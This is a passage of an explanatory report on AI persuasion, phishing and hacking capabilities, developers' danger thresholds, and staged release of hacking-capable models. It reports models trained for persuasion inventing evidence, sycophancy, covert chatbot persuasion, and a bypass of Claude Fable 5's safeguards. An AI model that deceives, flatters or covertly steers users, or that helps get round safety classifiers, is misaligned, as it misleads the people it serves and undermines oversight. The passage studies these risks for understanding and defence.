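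The results are clearer for donations. In the last experiment with expert persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fraud would not require a lasting effect, since the first payment is enough.

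### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered American voters used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

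The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change people's views moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, support would move by about 1 percentage point after eight weeks of hidden persuasion and by 21 points immediately after the open conversation.

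One reason for the weak result is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw an argument on the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did see an argument was still just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

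People who used even this mild version were more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably have a larger effect but also annoy more users.

Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should move easily and paid people to keep using the chatbot, so persuasion may be harder outside the experiment. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a model trained to persuade might have done better.

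For the forecast, the difficulty of measuring the effect matters as much as the effect's size. The experiment produced 92,308 sessions with the persuasive chatbot, but the confidence interval for the main result reached zero. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 13,600 people per group by the formula above, or fewer if the researchers also used participants' earlier answers to reduce the noise. Training a model this way would mean waiting two months for a score that might be due to chance.

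### Predicted persuasion as a reward signal

A persuader can avoid waiting for people to react by using a model that predicts their reactions. Researchers first collect conversations with real people and record how much each person's opinion changed. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict that change from the text. The reward model can score a new reply in seconds.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model from 56,283 conversations, which averaged nine minutes each and took more than 8,000 hours of people's time in total. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. In tests on new participants, this increased how far an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger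 model. The gain was much smaller for the leading companies' models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter.

Selecting replies with an imperfect predictor, or any other imperfect check, makes the chosen replies look better than they are. Suppose predicted and real persuasiveness are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration. The highest-scoring of 12 replies will, on average, be about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean in predicted persuasiveness, but only 0.3 × 1.63, or about 0.49, standard deviations above it in real persuasiveness.

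Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it changes how the chatbot writes, whereas picking among 12 drafts only selects from replies the chatbot would have written anyway. Training can push the chatbot towards kinds of reply that never appeared in the original conversations and that the predictor scores too highly.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training with a simulated listener. Their models played a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to convince another AI model, acting as a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the change in the juror's stated belief. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to identify.

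After 100 steps of training, the models were much better at convincing the juror. When the juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the smaller model raised it by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more in tests of selling houses and giving dietary advice, which they had not been trained to do.

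The rise in invented evidence was partly deception and partly error. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, and found that training had made them worse at recognising the false ones. Telling the models which methods were acceptable while also penalising dishonest ones reduced the problem, but made the models somewhat less persuasive.

No people took part, so the results don't show that the trained models would be better at persuading a human jury. The simulated juror may also have rewarded tactics that don't work on people. False information was among the methods most strongly associated with a large change in the juror's belief, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling a model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive to human participants. However, that instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only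 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying works.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models (2025)* reports that small models trained against one AI listener also became more persuasive to two others, though they remained less persuasive than the leading models. It is less clear whether such training carries over to people. The best evidence that a substitute for human feedback can work is the 2.3-point gain from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' reward model, but they built that model from an unusually large number of real conversations.

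### Does training on approval teach persuasion?

Developers may already be rewarding persuasion without meaning to when they train models on human preferences. People may prefer an answer because it is right or because it sounds convincing, and they often can't tell the difference. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

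The best-studied side effect of this training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy (2026)* reviews earlier work in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after training on human preferences. A likely reason is that people tend to prefer answers that support their own position, although the earlier work didn't establish whether the reward signal, the training algorithm or both caused the increase.

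A sycophantic model agrees with people, which is close to the opposite of changing their minds. It might strengthen opinions they already hold, though Lin and colleagues found that chatbots did this only slightly and had more effect on people who disagreed with the chatbot. Sycophancy could still help a model persuade indirectly by building trust, which matters more in a long relationship than in a ten-minute debate.

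Velez and colleagues provide one direct test of whether approval favours persuasion. They took 437 messages from users, generated a subtly persuasive and an openly persuasive reply to each, and scored the replies with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so training on approval would tend to discourage open persuasion. The comparison had no neutral replies, so it can't show whether approval would favour subtle persuasion over none.

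The two versions of GPT-4o are stronger evidence that persuasion can be a by-product of ordinary training. They were about the same size, yet the newer one shifted opinions by 3.5 points more, and a smaller share of its claims were accurate. OpenAI's later training must have caused most of that difference, but the company hasn't published enough to show which part of the training was responsible. Training for approval may have contributed, or the newer version may have learned to give longer, more detailed answers.

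### Phishing, where success is a click

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information such as a password. Spear phishing messages are personalised. Researchers can count clicks automatically, and the differences in click rates are large enough to detect in fairly small groups, so phishing studies have produced clearer comparisons than studies of political persuasion.

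*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails written by GPT-4 did better than generic phishing emails but much worse than emails people had designed using a set of psychological rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported that fully automated emails did as well as those written by human experts. The same results had already appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which noted that AI had needed human help to reach that level a year earlier.

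Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent harmless test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training.

| Trial | People | Generic emails | AI-written emails | Emails by skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
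| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 preprint | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

AI did much worse than the experts in the first trial and about as well as them in the second. That would be very fast progress, but both trials were small. If the 101 people in the second trial were split evenly among its four groups, each group had about 25, and the true click rates for AI and the experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. In the largest trial, people who personalised emails by hand still got more than twice as many clicks as AI.

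The difference may lie in the models, as Czybik and colleagues used open-weight models that an attacker could run privately and made little effort to optimise them. They regard their results as a lower limit. The three trials also had different participants and different emails, so we can't use them to calculate a growth rate comparable to the doubling times for hacking.

Cost may matter more than quality in phishing. Personalising an email with AI cost about $0.03, so at a 10% click rate, each click cost about $0.30. If a person earning $20 an hour spends ten minutes writing a better email, each click costs nearly $14 at a 24.2% click rate. An attacker targeting one particular victim might still prefer a human writer, but one who wants as many victims as possible would choose AI.

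Some studies measure how convincing an email looks instead of whether anyone clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)*, participants gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, compared with 3.77 for ordinary phishing emails. These ratings are easy to collect, but people judging an email in a study are already looking for deception, so their scores may not predict how they would respond to the same email in a busy inbox.

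### Learning from victims

Phishing is much easier to check than political persuasion because success can be measured in clicks. Detecting the difference between click rates of 3.9% and 10.0% takes about 270 people per group, by a calculation like the one above, compared with 2,450 for a 2-point change of opinion. A criminal also doesn't need an answer key or the participants' permission.

DeepSeek's training run used 5.3 million scored attempts. On the earlier assumptions, surveys would take about 5,100 years to match that number. Someone sending 100,000 phishing emails a day would need 53 days, and writing the emails would cost about $159,000 at $0.03 each. Phishing is therefore closer to hacking than to political persuasion in speed and scale.

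The feedback is worse than these figures imply, for three reasons. When no one clicks, a filter may have blocked the email, so the missing click may have nothing to do with how persuasive the email was. When someone does click, they may still notice the fraud before entering a password or sending money. And an attacker can't reset people the way they can reset a copy of a program. Someone who spots the deception may warn colleagues, and defenders can then block later messages, so a large experiment would spoil the conditions for its own later tests.

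Little is publicly known about whether criminals train models on victims' responses. Sanabria says they use AI to improve their messages, but that requires no training. None of the phishing trials fed data on clicks back into a model. Criminals can get some of the benefit of such training more simply by comparing two versions of a message and keeping the one that works better.

### One mistake or months of influence

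Phishing succeeds if the victim makes one mistake, and the victim only has to be fooled until the payment goes through. AI's influence on politics looks modest because its effects fade, but that fading doesn't protect people from fraud.

In romance and investment scams, criminals may spend weeks or months gaining someone's trust before asking for money. The payment is still a reliable check, but it comes late and gives only one result for hundreds of messages. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in persuasion generally, where a reward based only on the final outcome is rare and gives little information about which parts of the conversation worked. If the verifiability argument is right, AI should improve more slowly at these scams than at ordinary phishing, but no study has compared the two.

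Long-term political influence involves the same delay but doesn't end in a clear result. A persuader would have to keep reaching the same people, because the effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants during the eight weeks and found no clear sign that repetition increased the effect. A campaign that tried to learn from votes would get only one result per election, and couldn't separate its own effect from everything else that influenced the vote.

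## Which danger thresholds developers reached first, and why biology came before hacking

Developers added special safeguards for biology before hacking. Anthropic added them in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, while OpenAI gave no model the equivalent rating for hacking until February 2026. This order is surprising if easy checking drives progress, because AI should then have become dangerous at hacking first.

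### Six decisions in date order

Both companies use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" capability if it could open a new kind of route. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

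Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a similar threshold for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At first, the filters Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons.

| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Decision | Stated basis |
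|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, all models | Persuasion | Removed from tracked risks | Did not fit OpenAI's criteria |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Mainly biology | Level 3 safeguards | Could not rule out the need |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Biology and chemistry | First "High" | Precaution, no definitive evidence |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, all models | Persuasion | Threshold for "harmful manipulation" added | New risk category |
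| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking | First "High" | Precaution, no definitive evidence |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | First "Critical" | OpenAI believed the model met the threshold |

Only OpenAI's decisions allow a comparison of biology and hacking on one scale. Anthropic said its new safeguards were meant only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its decision isn't evidence that hacking skill was further behind. OpenAI rated both skills when it released ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can browse the web and operate a computer, and put hacking below High. It had found that neither this model nor its predecessors could complete a simulated attack on a network, even with hints.

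### Biology learned from text

OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires a model to give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can advise a novice using what it has read. The High threshold for hacking requires a model to remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which it can't do by giving advice alone.

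Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes models' knowledge of biology to their training texts. It also reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year on a test of virology troubleshooting. Reinforcement learning may have improved the reasoning behind those answers, but scoring them required no experiments.

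ChatGPT Agent's improvement also came largely from published knowledge. SecureBio found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that required finding and combining sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

This explains how biology could come first without any laboratory feedback, but not why OpenAI treated written knowledge as enough for a High rating when it was unclear how much that knowledge would help anyone in a laboratory.

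### A lower bar for a worse outcome

Biology came first partly because a biological attack could do more damage than a cyberattack. Anthropic gave two main reasons for focusing on biology: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to obtain. A developer that expects worse consequences has good reason to act when its models are less capable.

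OpenAI defines severe harm the same way for biology and hacking, but the skill needed to cause it differs. A novice who released a dangerous pathogen could conceivably kill thousands of people, while one who broke into a single company almost certainly would not. This is presumably why the hacking threshold requires automation or scale.

Trials suggest that the early ratings didn't reflect proof that AI helped novices more with biology than with hacking. Active Site's biology trial and RAND's first hacking trial both found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, though neither result was available when OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent.

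### Caution about what nobody could rule out

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards for any model it could not show was far enough below the threshold. It could no longer show this for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model needed them. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had also decided to use the safeguards on its next leading model even if the need was still unproven, partly to gain practice. The May 2025 date therefore depends on Anthropic's release schedule as well as on Opus 4's abilities.

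OpenAI likewise had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that a series of small improvements could move a model past the threshold even if none of them looked important alone.

But caution alone can't explain why biology came first, because OpenAI gave almost the same reason for its first High rating in hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, saying that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

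OpenAI seems to have been more cautious about biology than about hacking. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and on two other biology tests it fell short of expert scores that OpenAI now uses as thresholds. In hacking, OpenAI withheld the High rating until a model passed all three hacking tests, and GPT-5.2-Codex did not get the rating because its performance was not consistent enough.

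On OpenAI's consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. If this test decided the rating, OpenAI's first High rating for hacking could just as easily have come one model earlier or later.

### Hacking overtakes biology in 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in hacking but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It gave its first High rating in hacking in February 2026. In July it still rated its GPT-5.6 models High rather than Critical.

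Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first Critical rating. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra had produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the rating rested on demonstrated ability and not only on caution.

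Biology stayed at High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold on all four biology tests for that level. Scores also changed little on ProtocolQA, a written test of correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures. In July 2025, every OpenAI model tested scored below the median expert's 42%. In September 2026, Astra scored 41%, or 45% if its refusals count as correct answers. Models did improve at virology troubleshooting, where Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had seen.

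The timing fits the idea that hacking overtook biology once developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill rose steadily as this training increased. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to show whether the same happened with its models. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software flaws, so targeted training may have contributed. The Critical threshold in biology may also be harder to reach, since a model must either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

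Developers seem to have rated biology as dangerous before hacking mostly because the possible harm was more severe and they were being cautious, though what models had learned from text gave them a real reason for caution. The order is still evidence against the simple prediction that AI would become dangerous at hacking first, at least as developers judge danger. Hacking skill could still be growing faster, because a rating marks a level of ability, not a rate of growth.

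### How poor measurement changes the date

Skills that are hard to check in training are usually hard to evaluate as well. A developer may therefore declare that a model has reached a threshold early, because it can't rule out the danger, or late, because it can't detect it.

Suppose two skills are equally advanced, both double every year, and both become dangerous at a score of 100. Tests of one have a standard error of 5 points, and tests of the other have a standard error of 30. To be 95% sure which side of 100 a skill is on, a developer needs a margin of 1.64 standard errors, which is about 8 points for the first skill and 49 for the second. These numbers are invented to illustrate how large the effect can be.

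| Developer's rule | Well-measured skill | Poorly measured skill |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless sure the skill is below 100 | At 92, about 1.5 months early | At 51, about 12 months early |
| Act only when sure the skill is above 100 | At 108, about 1.4 months late | At 149, about 7 months late |

Under the cautious rule, the poorly measured skill gets safeguards about ten months before the other, although the two skills are identical. The real gap between OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and hacking was less than seven months.

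OpenAI resolved its doubts much faster in hacking than in biology. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Twenty-five days later, it had working exploits and believed that the model met the threshold. In biology, OpenAI was unsure in July 2025 whether ChatGPT Agent deserved a High rating. More than 13 months later, it still described Astra's High rating as precautionary and said that further laboratory studies with novices might change the conclusion. Astra may have been well above the hacking threshold, which would have made that decision easier, but a working exploit is also much quicker to obtain than laboratory trial results.

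Refusals make biology even harder to measure. Astra scored 63% on one set of questions about tacit knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure to avoid underestimating a model, which is another way uncertainty leads to an earlier rating.

There are also signs that a developer could be too late in declaring that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI said it was difficult to set thresholds for three of its four tests of Critical ability, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It retired two older tests. In one, the name of a setting revealed how many answers were correct. The other used a computer model to score DNA designs, so an AI might have earned a high score by copying that model's mistakes. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that it has no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on a newer test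 of simulated laboratory work. A model could therefore reach a worrying level on that test without triggering any decision.

### Persuasion drops off one list and joins another

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped rating them on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

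OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said persuasion didn't meet these criteria, but didn't specify which ones. Measurability is a likely candidate, because lasting changes of opinion are hard to detect.

However, OpenAI also created a list of "research categories", partly for skills that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and left persuasion off that list too. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to this omission. The omission suggests that OpenAI mainly doubted that persuasion could cause harm on the scale it tracks. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

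Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework, according to Winsome Marketing's description of an announcement by Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists large-scale fraud and scams among Meta's hacking thresholds, which therefore cover part of persuasion. Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in these frameworks and where to put it. OpenAI has no persuasion threshold, so the lack of a High rating for persuasion is no evidence that its models persuade poorly.

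### Other reasons hacking might lead

Even if hacking skill grows fastest, easy checking may not be the reason. The table lists four other possible explanations and, for each, a result that would favour it over easy checking.

| Alternative reason | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Models learn from an enormous amount of public code | Slow progress in programming languages that have thorough automatic tests but little public code |
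| Coding tools make a lot of money | Equally fast progress in skills with high demand but poor checks, such as business advice |
| Hacking is wholly digital | Equally fast progress in digital skills with poor checks, such as staying hidden from a company's security staff |
| Developers train models directly for security work | Little progress in hacking when developers remove security tasks but keep other coding practice |

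Commercial demand for coding agents is strong. Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* describes them as one of the most profitable uses of AI. But METR found much slower progress in self-driving than in mathematics, even though self-driving also has great commercial value. Demand can also speed progress through easy checking, because a company that expects to earn money from coding will pay for more practice tasks with automatic tests.

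Digital access can't be the whole explanation either, because written persuasion is also digital and shows little sign of fast growth, although there is a limit to how far opinions can shift. The best evidence on direct security training is Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security material. The comparison is evidence against such training being the main cause, but it can't rule that out.

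A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same coding tasks with the same amount of computing. One copy would receive accurate test results, and the others results with a known share of errors. If hacking skill grew almost as fast in the copies that received many errors, easy checking would matter less than its supporters think. The experiment would test the effect of the checks' accuracy, but not of their speed or cost.

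### Why no common unit compares the three domains

For hacking, researchers can calculate doubling times because tasks can always get longer. Biology scores are mostly percentages, so a score can double from 40% to 80% but not again. Persuasion studies measure points on an opinion scale, which also has a maximum. A 10% annual rise in a biology score can't be called slower than a doubling of the hacking time horizon, because the two numbers measure different things.

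Applying time horizons to every domain wouldn't solve the problem. An experiment might need five hours of work spread over three weeks while cells grow, and neither figure measures its difficulty. Current models also can't do most of the physical work by themselves. In persuasion, a two-hour conversation may be easier than a ten-minute one because the persuader has more time.

Comparing models with human experts stops working once a model beats nearly every expert, because its rank can then barely change however much it improves. On the virology questions OpenAI uses, an expert at about the 80th percentile scores 31%, and Astra scored 56%. Expected deaths or financial losses would provide a shared unit, but they depend on attackers, materials and defences as well as the model's skill.

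Developers rate biology and hacking on the same scale, but the ratings only put levels of danger in order, so the step from High to Critical need not be the same size in both domains. Ratings are also hard to compare between companies. Many hacking thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers have to judge for themselves what this means. OpenAI's own ratings may not stay comparable over time either. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its framework.

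Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing tasks within one domain. For example, they could time experts on two sets of hacking tasks, one that a program can score and one that a panel of defenders must judge, and then calculate a doubling time for each.

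## Staged release of models that can hack: Project Glasswing, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

As AI models got much better at hacking in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI turned to staged release. The companies gave selected defenders (people who maintain software or protect networks) access to hacking abilities that they withheld from the public.

| Model | Release | Who got its strongest hacking functions | What the public got |
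|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations, with about 150 more from June | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Existing partners, who received the same model as Claude Mythos 5 | The model, with a weaker one answering flagged requests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | A small group of testers, then vetted defenders | The model, with stricter refusals and monitoring |

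### How much a head start is worth

A staged release gives defenders time before attackers can download an equally good model and run it privately. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag the best models by four to seven months. If the best models' time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow 1.8 to 2.8 times during that lag. If the best model can handle eight-hour tasks today, the best models will handle tasks of about 14 to 22 hours by the time an open-weight model can handle eight-hour ones.

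Fast growth makes early access more valuable. If time horizons doubled only once a year, the same lag would give defenders' models time horizons only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those of models attackers could download. Fast growth also makes it riskier to wait for evidence of harm, because much stronger models may exist by the time attacks become visible.

But faster growth doesn't give defenders more months, and most of their work takes a fixed amount of time. They also need early access to each new model, since it may find flaws that the last one missed. A model with a time horizon 2.8 times as long won't necessarily find 2.8 times as many flaws.

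Mythos Preview had a head start of about seven months over open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5, became available to download in November, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The think tank IAPS had predicted this timing well in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, which estimated that Chinese developers could reach Mythos Preview's level by November 2026 or sooner.

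### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and said it first needed safeguards that could block such models' most dangerous outputs. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers.

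The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Some of these increases may reflect more searching as well as a better model.

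Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks this work gave these totals on 2 November, for all its models together:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
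| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings without an independent review, so some may be false alarms. In May, maintainers had repaired 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more repairs soon because it was still early in the usual 90-day period before publication. The share had not risen by November, when maintainers had repaired about 12% of all reported findings, but that figure covers flaws of every severity and many of the reports were recent.

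Outsiders found these results hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that others can later confirm it hasn't changed the details.

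Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's records almost five months into the project. He found 202 repaired flaws in the detailed public list, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic updated the list only occasionally, which might explain part of the gap. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but anyone could have made the same count.

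### Claude Fable 5 and the government's order

For Fable 5, Anthropic relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifiers also flag attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. Such copying could help open-weight developers catch up.

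In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody in those tests tried to get around them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Defenders therefore lost Mythos 5, though they presumably kept Mythos Preview, since the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

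The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

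This is good evidence that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what the bypass might have produced on harder targets. It also comes from Anthropic, which wanted to redeploy the model. The government said little in public about its reasons. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

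Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July, after almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Weaker models could reproduce the results that had led to the loss of access.

Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases. It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On this scale, severity would depend on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it.

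Fable 5 gave security teams little help because it passed much of their work to Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's totals don't show how many flaws each model found.

### GPT-6 Astra and vetted access

OpenAI already had an access programme for defenders, Daybreak, when it delayed Astra in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer restrictions on security work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for hacking. Applicants have to prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue users were to follow.

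For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. In a test using requests designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. OpenAI wrote the test, so the result may not carry over to methods it didn't think of. Classifiers also screen requests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI considers high-risk.

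In OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 component, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Most of the published results for defenders cover Daybreak as a whole rather than Astra alone. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues found in 65 open-source projects, 661 fixes written for them, and 458 fixes that maintainers accepted.

Of the issues OpenAI reported, 24% have an accepted repair, twice the share of Anthropic's reports that led to a known repair. The projects and counting methods differ, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's models are better. A likelier reason is that OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits write and test repairs themselves, which leaves the maintainers less to do.

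### How automatic checks help defenders

The check that makes hacking easy to practise also helps people repair software. A defender can run an exploit against a private copy of a program, and if it works, the flaw is real. After changing the code, the defender runs the exploit again to see whether it fails, then runs the program's ordinary tests to see whether the repair broke anything. A model can repeat this cycle many times without a person judging each attempt.

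Daybreak's tools follow this cycle. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in free model use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that their teams confirmed flaws and checked repairs while the water systems kept running.

Defenders still can't check their work with as much certainty as attackers can. When an exploit fails after a repair, defenders know only that one route is closed. Another route to the same flaw may remain, and ordinary tests may miss a problem the repair caused.

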